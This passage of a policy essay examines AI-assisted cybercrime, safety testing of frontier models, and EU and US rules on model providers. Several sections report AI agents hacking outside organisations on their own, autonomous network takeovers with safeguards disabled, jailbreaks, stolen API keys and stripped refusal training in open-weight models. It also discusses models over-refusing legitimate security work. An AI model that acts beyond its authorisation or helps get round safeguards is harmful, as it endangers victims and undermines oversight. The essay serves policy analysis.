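Academics who study criminal forums have no product to sell. Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, used more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages written over more than 15 years. They describe two possible futures. In one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, a single person can buy a packaged system that works much like a criminal gang and let it run. In the other, "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier to get started in cybercrime but change little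 about how the business works.

The study found a lot of interest in AI among cybercriminals but little evidence that it had disrupted cybercrime. Criminals who could already program used models as other programmers do, to check for errors and to generate code they would otherwise have looked up and pasted in. People with little skill gained little, because ready-made scripts served them better. The idea that chatbots would teach newcomers to hack also seemed overstated, since newcomers valued company and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge. AI had made a real difference mainly in areas that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

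The study also reports encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm, a more favourable conclusion than Talos drew from attackers' prompt logs. Forums also include people complaining that the model wouldn't help them, whom Talos would mostly have missed.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the forum Dread, reached a similar conclusion eight months later. It divides the criminal process into six stages. A single community devoted to hacking contained 62 percent of the AI-related content, and 86 percent of that content belonged to the early stages, when people acquire skills and tools. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. The paper concludes that the popular view that AI lowers barriers throughout cybercrime is only partly correct.

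The pattern on Dread, one of the forums where the British seller advertised ransomware, resembles Anthropic's data, in which most people used the model to prepare and few used it inside a victim's network. The two sources are independent and have different weaknesses, but their findings are similar on at which stages of an attack criminals use AI, and much less similar on how much it helps.

One reason may be that they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues deliberately studied the ordinary criminal underground and left out governments and serious organised crime, so neither of the espionage groups would appear in their data. Forum posts also record only what people choose to discuss, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it quiet.

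AI could also increase total harm substantially while helping most criminals only a little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 criminals each cause one unit of harm a year. AI lets 990 of them cause 5 percent more, and lets the other 10 cause 20 times as much. The first group adds 49.5 units and the second adds 190, so total harm rises by about 24 percent, and almost four fifths of the increase comes from 1 percent of the criminals. A researcher reading their forum would correctly report that AI had changed little for nearly everyone there. Nobody knows whether the real distribution looks like this, but the possibility means that the forum studies and Anthropic's cases do not necessarily contradict each other.

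In a paper published in March 2026, Hughes and colleagues dismissed scenarios in which AI systems break out and take over other computers as seeming like science fiction. Four months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not undermine the researchers' findings about the forums, but it shows that judgements about the models can quickly become outdated.

### What current models can do with safeguards off

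On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of the newest models' capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that the two OpenAI models had to take over without human help. No criminals took part in the test, which measured capability rather than misuse. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasises that the testers had disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions do with safeguards on.

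Unlike many simulated networks of its kind, Zero Energy had no route in planted by its designers. A security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received a goal, administrative control of the part of the network used for research, and no other guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

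Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

As recently as April, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Sceptics fairly observed that AI only repeated familiar attacks in the JADEPUFFER and 3AM cases, but the best models can now do more than that.

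The test made some things easier than they would be in reality. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders and responding to them. The testers had switched off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most company networks. However, Zorz notes the institute's view that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could each improve the results.

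The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That would require giving the same task to people of different skill levels, some with the model and some without, and comparing how far they got. The beginners in Hughes and colleagues' data could use either a chatbot that wrote mediocre code or a ready-made script that already worked. No ready-made script does what Astra did to Zero Energy, so a beginner who obtained such a model without its safeguards, and could set it up and give it a target, could gain far more than the people in that study did.

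## What the law requires of model providers

Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to write ransomware and uses it to lock a dentist's office out of its files. The criminal has committed extortion and broken into a computer, which were already crimes before chatbots existed. It is much less clear whether the chatbot's provider has broken any law. The EU's AI Act has three sets of rules that might apply: a list of banned practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and duties on providers of general-purpose models.

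### The dentist's case under the AI Act

The list of banned practices does not include writing malware. The closest entry covers AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but ransomware encrypts files without persuading anyone.

The criminal's request does not make the chatbot a high-risk system either, because extortion is not one of the listed fields. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot could be high-risk if the provider's terms do not exclude screening job applicants. From December 2027, the provider might then have to manage reasonably foreseeable misuse of the chatbot, which on a broad reading includes ransomware. This would be an odd basis for the duty, since a competitor with the same model and better-drafted terms would not have it.

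High-risk systems must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use or output. This rule mainly protects systems from hijackers. The criminal here is a customer typing into the chatbot like anyone else, so the rule probably would not help the dentist.

Whether the criminal is a deployer depends on whether the crime counts as professional activity. Extortion is arguably a professional activity for someone who makes a living from it, but a teenager who carries out an attack for fun is probably not acting professionally. The answer makes little practical difference, because most duties on deployers apply only to high-risk systems. One duty applies more widely. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act in July, deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and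 this duty might extend to a ransomware gang.

The duties on model providers apply regardless of how people use the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and have a copyright policy. It must also publish a summary of its training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to address criminal misuse.

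### What makes a risk systemic

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale from a model to the products that companies build on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that it is still uncertain whether a risk must meet all three requirements.

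The attack on the dentist meets hardly any of the conditions for a systemic risk. It does not affect the EU market, and it may not depend on an advanced model, since criminals can buy or copy ready-made ransomware. But a single model could pose a systemic risk if it might help thousands of people attack thousands of small firms, or help someone shut down a power grid.

Regulators cannot easily measure capabilities before they know which models to examine, so the Act starts with computing power. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers often estimate this number with the formula

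training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. Nothing in particular happens to a model's ability to write ransomware between those two points.

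The threshold creates only a presumption, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on factors such as its tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. When it published the document, the Commission estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies developed such models.

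If the dentist's attacker used a smaller model that nobody has designated, its provider had no duty under these rules to prevent the misuse, however effective the ransomware was. If the attacker used one of the leading models, the provider had to manage the general risk of cyberattacks, but this attack alone would not show that it had failed to do so.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as a malicious user might, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also track and report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

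The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with help from the Commission's AI Office, gives the details of the law's broad requirements. It names four systemic risks that every provider following it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. For each risk, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or limit the model's release.

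The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The description covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. Including barriers to entry brings the Code much closer to covering ordinary crime. For example, Claude lowered those barriers for the British ransomware seller who relied on it.

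It is unclear whether the Code covers harm from many small attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model enables 5,000 beginners to attack one small firm each, causing an average of 40,000 euros in damage. The total damage is 200 million euros, but no single attack is large or sophisticated, so a provider could argue that the Code does not apply. The better reading is probably that lower barriers matter under the Code because they multiply small attacks, but neither a court nor the AI Office has settled the question.

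The reporting duty might apply to a single case, because the Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident. A dentist who permanently lost every patient's records might have suffered such harm, if the attack counts as an incident involving the AI system. But a provider can report only incidents it knows about, and neither the dentist nor the police will usually know which chatbot wrote the program.

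Following the Code is voluntary, and providers can comply with the Act in another way. The preamble to the European Union's July amendments states that codes of practice do not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the Code does. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they comply, and the AI Office may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

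Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. They doubt that these measures suit AI agents. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. The external evaluations required by the Code happen at set intervals and can miss misuse that develops in between. Gardhouse and colleagues have more confidence in limiting access and releasing models in stages, but these measures do little once a criminal has access.

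Even so, the Code would make it hard for a provider to defend having no safeguards against ransomware. The provider would have to explain why it considered the risk acceptable, and its usage policy would show that it knew about the danger. The Act therefore gives the dentist some assurance that a leading provider has tested its model and tried to prevent misuse.

### What the AI Office has done so far

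The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but they became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, and a provider that fails to answer or gives misleading information risks a fine.

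The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

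The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

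These cases are about what the models did on their own, so they will not establish what a provider owes the victims of its customers. The Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The provider in the dentist's case could not rely on the exclusion for research and testing, because the criminal used a chatbot that was already on sale.

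Part of the inquiry is relevant to misuse. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". A provider that has to explain its monitoring to a regulator has a reason to improve it, even without a fine.

The AI Office will struggle to check the answers in depth. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request. The July amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. In November, civil society groups were urging European leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). So far the public record contains questions but no finding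 that a provider did too little to stop people from writing malware.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models, which are even less relevant to the dentist's case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

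The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight.

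The dentist's loss is too small to qualify. The 5,000 hypothetical attacks would not qualify either, because they are separate incidents. The same would be true of 50,000 such attacks, even though they would cause 2 billion euros of damage. The condition about human oversight excludes still more attacks. If a criminal used a model's code to cause a billion dollars' worth of damage but directed the attack personally, the attack would apparently fall outside the part of the definition on cyberattacks. An attack in which a model worked on its own, as the two Astra models did in the Zero Energy test, comes much closer to qualifying.

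New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or 1 billion dollars in damage, but later amendments based the law largely on California's. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to a November 2026 summary in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained when the governor signed it.

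An audit might reveal that a company's filters do not work as described, and better filters against catastrophic attacks would probably stop some ordinary ones too. Any benefit to the dentist is a by-product, because lawmakers in these states chose to regulate rare disasters and leave everyday computer crime to the criminal law.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over its AI tool, Grok, under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. The July amendments to the AI Act then added systems that generate such material to the Act's list of prohibitions.

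This ban has no computing threshold and no minimum number of victims, so even a small company with a cheap model can break it. A provider can be in breach without intending its system to produce such material. It is in breach if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The regulation does not specify how often an output must recur to count as reproducible. If a forbidden request succeeds 2 percent of the time, a user who tries it 50 times will probably succeed at least once, so a regulator should test what a user can get through repeated attempts rather than on the first try.

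The safeguards must allow for foreseeable circumvention, so a provider cannot defend itself simply by showing that the user broke its rules with a cleverly worded prompt. Recital 12, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the ban, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, using filters, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. When someone reports a successful circumvention, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, given how it was released.

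According to the recital, the ban should also not prevent providers from developing systems that can technically generate or manipulate images. Lawmakers accepted that a good image generator could in principle produce the forbidden pictures, and they regulated how easily a user can get them.

A deployer commits a separate violation by using any AI system for the purpose of making such material, whether the system lacked safeguards or the deployer defeated them. Using a system with inadequate safeguards for lawful purposes is not a violation by the deployer. Provider and deployer can therefore both be in breach, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. The prohibition does not cover purely private users, whom the Act does not treat as deployers, but the regulation leaves criminal prosecution open, which is the more natural way to deal with someone who makes such pictures at home.

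### Could the same rule cover malware?

If legislators replaced the words about images with "malicious software" and changed nothing else, every model that programs well would meet the condition about foreseeable and reproducible outcomes, because ransomware has much in common with ordinary software. The rule would then depend entirely on whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

The adequacy of a provider's safeguards is much easier to judge for images than for code. A filter can detect that a picture is realistic, shows a naked body and includes a face resembling a real person's, and a provider can refuse all such pictures while blocking few legitimate uses. Some programs are legitimate only if the computer's owner consents, and a provider that refused all of them would have to refuse backup software, remote support and most security testing.

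A provider facing fines for malicious code and no penalty for refusing defenders would also have a reason to refuse too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that two providers each receive 1,000 malicious and 100,000 legitimate security requests:

| | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 10 | 30,000 |
| Provider B | 50 | 2,000 |

A stops 40 more malicious requests than B but refuses 28,000 more legitimate ones, or 700 for each extra malicious request stopped. A rule that counted only malicious answers would still favour A. This danger is realistic, given how often the models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused defenders. A malware rule would need to measure harmful answers and also wrongful refusals, which the image ban can largely ignore.

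A narrower version looks more workable. Legislators could ban systems that reproducibly supply working ransomware to users who have made their criminal purpose clear. Testers could check this with a fixed set of requests, as Scale AI did. Honest customers would lose nothing, because Anthropic already refuses to help even verified professionals with extortion. Criminals could evade the ban by hiding their purpose or asking for the program in pieces. But Talos found that many attackers got help without any sophisticated technique, so a rule that stopped only careless attackers would still stop a fair number.

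The image rule also requires a system meant to generate intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The equivalent for attack tools is proof that the target's owner has authorised a test, similar to the confirmation that Anthropic's access programme already requires from some companies. Legislators could require such checks for the most dangerous capabilities, but they would also have to decide how to treat small firms and independent researchers who cannot easily provide the paperwork.

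The duty to correct reported misuse would transfer best, because it doesn't require a complete definition of malware beforehand. If a researcher shows that a certain kind of prompt reliably produces ransomware, the provider knows what to fix and a regulator can check whether it did. The duty would address the sort of failure AISI exposed in its ten-minute attack, which used a publicly known weakness. The prohibition on users would add little, because writing ransomware to extort money is already a crime.

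### How much can rules on providers achieve?

Opponents of provider-focused rules argue that the law places obligations on the wrong party, because a provider cannot foresee every misuse, cannot prevent all the misuse it does foresee, and has no control over much of what happens afterwards.

The point about foresight is the weakest of these for malware. Providers already expect this category of misuse, and a rule about it does not require them to foresee each new method of attack.

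Preventing misuse is harder, because experts can defeat the safeguards and many malicious requests look exactly like legitimate ones. If the law held a provider in breach whenever someone obtained ransomware from its model, the provider would have to either break the law or withdraw a useful product. Gardhouse and colleagues add that misuse is usually designed to avoid detection, so even a careful review may not reveal it.

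The provider cannot delete the ransomware once the criminal has copied it, and it cannot control a model that another company has published for anyone to download.

These are good arguments against making the provider guarantee the result, but they are much less persuasive against requiring it to take reasonable measures. Banks have a comparable duty to guard against money laundering. Regulators can punish a bank that does not check its customers or ignores obvious warning signs, but they do not expect it to recognise every criminal payment. The duty also leads some banks to close the accounts of innocent customers who look too risky, much as a cautious model refuses an honest security tester.

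Supporters of provider rules can also cite Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that providers have far greater leverage over misuse than the businesses deploying AI agents, because providers decide when to release a capability, who gets access and which security measures to build in. If every shop with a chatbot had to build its own defences against people asking for malware, thousands of businesses would do the same work, and most would do it badly. A regulator would also have to supervise all of them, whereas Borak counted just over 30 companies that received the first requests.

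Providers that host their own models can also see patterns that nobody else can. One request for a file-encrypting program reveals very little, but the same account may ask the next day how to delete backups and the day after for a ransom note. If the provider stores these requests, it can connect them and close the account. It can also fix a weakness it finds in a safeguard for every user at once, while the police have to find offenders one by one, often in countries that will not extradite them.

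Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that, in the United States, software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks they had little practical control over. If the law placed no duty on model providers, a user such as a dentist would bear more of the consequences of the providers' decisions without having any part in them.

The effect of a provider's safeguards depends on whether the criminals it refuses can get help elsewhere. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 malicious requests a month and stops 60 percent of them, so that 4,000 succeed. A better filter that stops 80 percent would cut that number to 2,000. If half of the people behind the additional refusals get the same help from another model, the filter prevents 1,000 successes instead of 2,000, which is still a lot for one change by one company. If nearly all of them do, the filter improves the provider's own record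 but does almost nothing to protect victims.

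## Misuse that no provider is placed to stop

If one provider turns a criminal away, they may find help where no provider will intervene. They can run an open-weight model on their own computer, use someone else's account, or go to a provider that the law can't reach or that doesn't care about misuse.

### A model on the user's own computer

If the person who attacked the dentist's office had downloaded a model instead of opening an account, the provider would have had no requests to monitor and no account to close. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out that developers permanently lose these controls when they publish weights.

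A downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily reverse it. The developer cannot fix this in copies already downloaded, which keep working as long as someone keeps the files.

Some open models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

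Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. It also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai then published the weights, and anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

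Many people use open models through a hosting company, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. The host can filter requests and ban customers much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, though a banned customer can take the same weights to another host. A criminal who wants complete privacy may have to run a weaker model on their own hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

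Many of the provider's legal duties remain because they apply before release. Under the AI Act, the provider of a leading open-weight model must still assess the model's systemic risks. The decision to release it matters more than for a closed model because nobody can undo the release.

The later duties shrink because a provider can't report an incident it never hears about, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone may download them. The preamble to the EU's ban on abuse imagery partly allows for this by tying the corrective measures expected of a provider to how it released the system. Criminal law still applies in full to the attacker.

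### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag grew by one day each day after that because its score did not change.

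The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber abilities, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for older models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure came from simulated networks in which the model had to sustain a long attack. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulations.

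CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A single test can give a very different impression. According to Axios, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every closed model had a perfect safeguard against one hacking skill, no open model had any, and open models lagged closed ones by six months, criminals would get the skill six months after it first appeared in a closed model. The safeguard would then no longer protect anyone against that skill, but it would still hold back any newer skills the closed models had gained. So a safeguard that only closed models have delays misuse, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time. Six months' warning can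 help a hospital that installs security updates every month, but it does little for one that never updates its servers.

Defenders sometimes have more time than the published lags indicate. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who gained months that this kind of comparison leaves out.

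However, a published fix can help attackers until users install it. In a study that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. Months of warning are of limited use if attackers can act in the last few days, between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users.

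### Somebody else's account

Criminals can steal access to a closed model instead of waiting for an open one to match it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. During several break-ins, the attackers also took API keys for AI models. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity service and continuing an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One attacker also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

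The attackers stole the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into the company's own systems. A stolen key is worth money and lets a criminal run attacks at somebody else's expense. It also helps hide the criminal, because the activity appears in the provider's records under the rightful owner's account.

It is not obvious who the "user" was during those three weeks. The thieves gave the model its instructions, so they were users in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic's usage policy covered them too. But the account belonged to a customer who presumably had a history of normal work and who, unlike the thieves, had agreed to the terms. The customer was hardly the deployer of these attacks under the AI Act, because the thieves were acting on their own authority. The law can therefore distinguish the thieves from the customer quite well, but the provider has only the key to identify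 who is using the account.

Most technical safeguards still work when someone uses a stolen key. The requests pass through the provider's machines, where the model can refuse them, a filter can block them and staff can disable the key. The provider's legal duties also stay the same. But safeguards that depend on knowing the customer fail. The identity check was done on the key's owner, not the thief, and a ban cuts off the owner while the thief moves on to another key. If the key belongs to a security company, even requests for attack code may look like the company's usual work.

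In another, longer case in the report, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for political reasons, used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist rotated between several keys, and the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform.

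Customers can limit this kind of misuse by protecting their keys and investigating activity they did not request. Anthropic limits keys in its Defense Access tier to seven days. Under that limit, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had the key for a week at most, unless they could still steal its replacement.

### Providers that the law cannot reach

Criminals also buy stolen access from brokers and resellers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in Anthropic's report sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A reseller like this could monitor its customers for misuse and close their accounts, but it does not want to.

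Any company that hosts a model can use the same safeguards, wherever it is based, but it is hard to make an unwilling company do so by law. Some of the companies that received the AI Office's first requests are in Asia, so distance alone does not put a provider out of reach. But a fine will worry only a company that has money in Europe or wants to keep doing business there. It will not worry someone who sells altered chatbots anonymously on a criminal forum, whom the police must first identify.

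A provider can also obey its own country's law and still do little about malware. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who thinks China's AI rules address political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking. In the United States, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models reportedly did not cover open models as of August.

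A government has much more power over a provider that is within its jurisdiction and hosts its own models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. No government can make GLM-5.2 unavailable in this way, because people already have copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

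### Whether strict safeguards only move misuse

If criminals have so many alternatives, strict safeguards at one company might only change which model they use. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that nobody can reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning people any longer.

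Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting closed models mainly takes tools away from defenders. Open models are only a few months behind, and attackers can adapt them to their own needs, so attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models whose providers watch and block them. Saxe would make the best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

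Some criminals switch to an uncensored model after a refusal, as Talos saw one attacker do, but many evidently still want closed models. The Russian-speaking espionage group GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage of its operations. The ShinyHunters affiliates could have downloaded a model for free, though they may have valued the free computing power and the cover more than Claude's abilities. Another criminal group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. It probably would not have gone to that trouble if an open model were just as good. Anthropic sees only the criminals who try to use Claude, so these cases cannot show how many prefer open models.

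Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, provide a more systematic test, a framework for assessing an open model's marginal risk over closed models and older technology. It has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI. For a beginner who uses an open model to attack small firms through known weaknesses, the steps might go like this:

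1. Specify the threat. A beginner breaks into firms that have not installed available updates, locks their files and demands money.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. It is already considerable, because criminals share ready-made ransomware and some closed models answer malicious requests.
3. Examine the existing defences. Updates and backups work well, but many small firms neglect them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models can clearly help with such attacks, but nobody has compared real beginners with and without them.
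5. Ask how difficult the added risk is to defend against. Each weakness already has a repair, although more attacks would leave less time to install it.
6. State the uncertainties. The largest is whether AI agents will make attacks so cheap that neglected firms suffer many more of them.

The added risk in this case looks modest, so the substitution argument is fairly strong. It is much weaker for a model that finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software, because few criminals could find such flaws before, ready-made scripts are no substitute, and no patch exists at the time of the attack. Safeguards on the most capable closed models therefore matter most for abilities that open models do not yet have.

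The framework can mislead when each company takes the others' failings as its baseline. An open-weight provider can say that its model adds little risk because criminals can jailbreak closed ones, while a closed provider can say that better safeguards would achieve little because open models exist. Both may be right about their own product, yet total risk can keep rising even though no single release seems to add much.

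The baseline also changes after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, because further training can weaken a model's protections. It recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks, among other threats. Researchers have since learned much more about what these models can do, but still know little about how much harm the models add.

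Even when criminals do switch, a safeguard may reduce the harm they cause. Let d be the share of refused criminals who find another model, and q the harm they do with it as a fraction of what they would have done with the first one. If the others give up, then

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × q

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of the malicious users a closed model refuses switch to an open model, which lets them do 70 percent as much harm. The refusals still prevent 37 percent of the harm these users would have caused. If the open model lets them do 95 percent as much harm, the figure falls to about 15 percent. The benefit of refusing shrinks as open models get closer to closed ones in capability, but it reaches zero only if everyone switches and can do just as much harm.

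Delay and lower quality support this reply better than cost does. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 got about equally far, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well. A criminal who switches to an open model may therefore save money, at least if they pay a host instead of buying the hardware.

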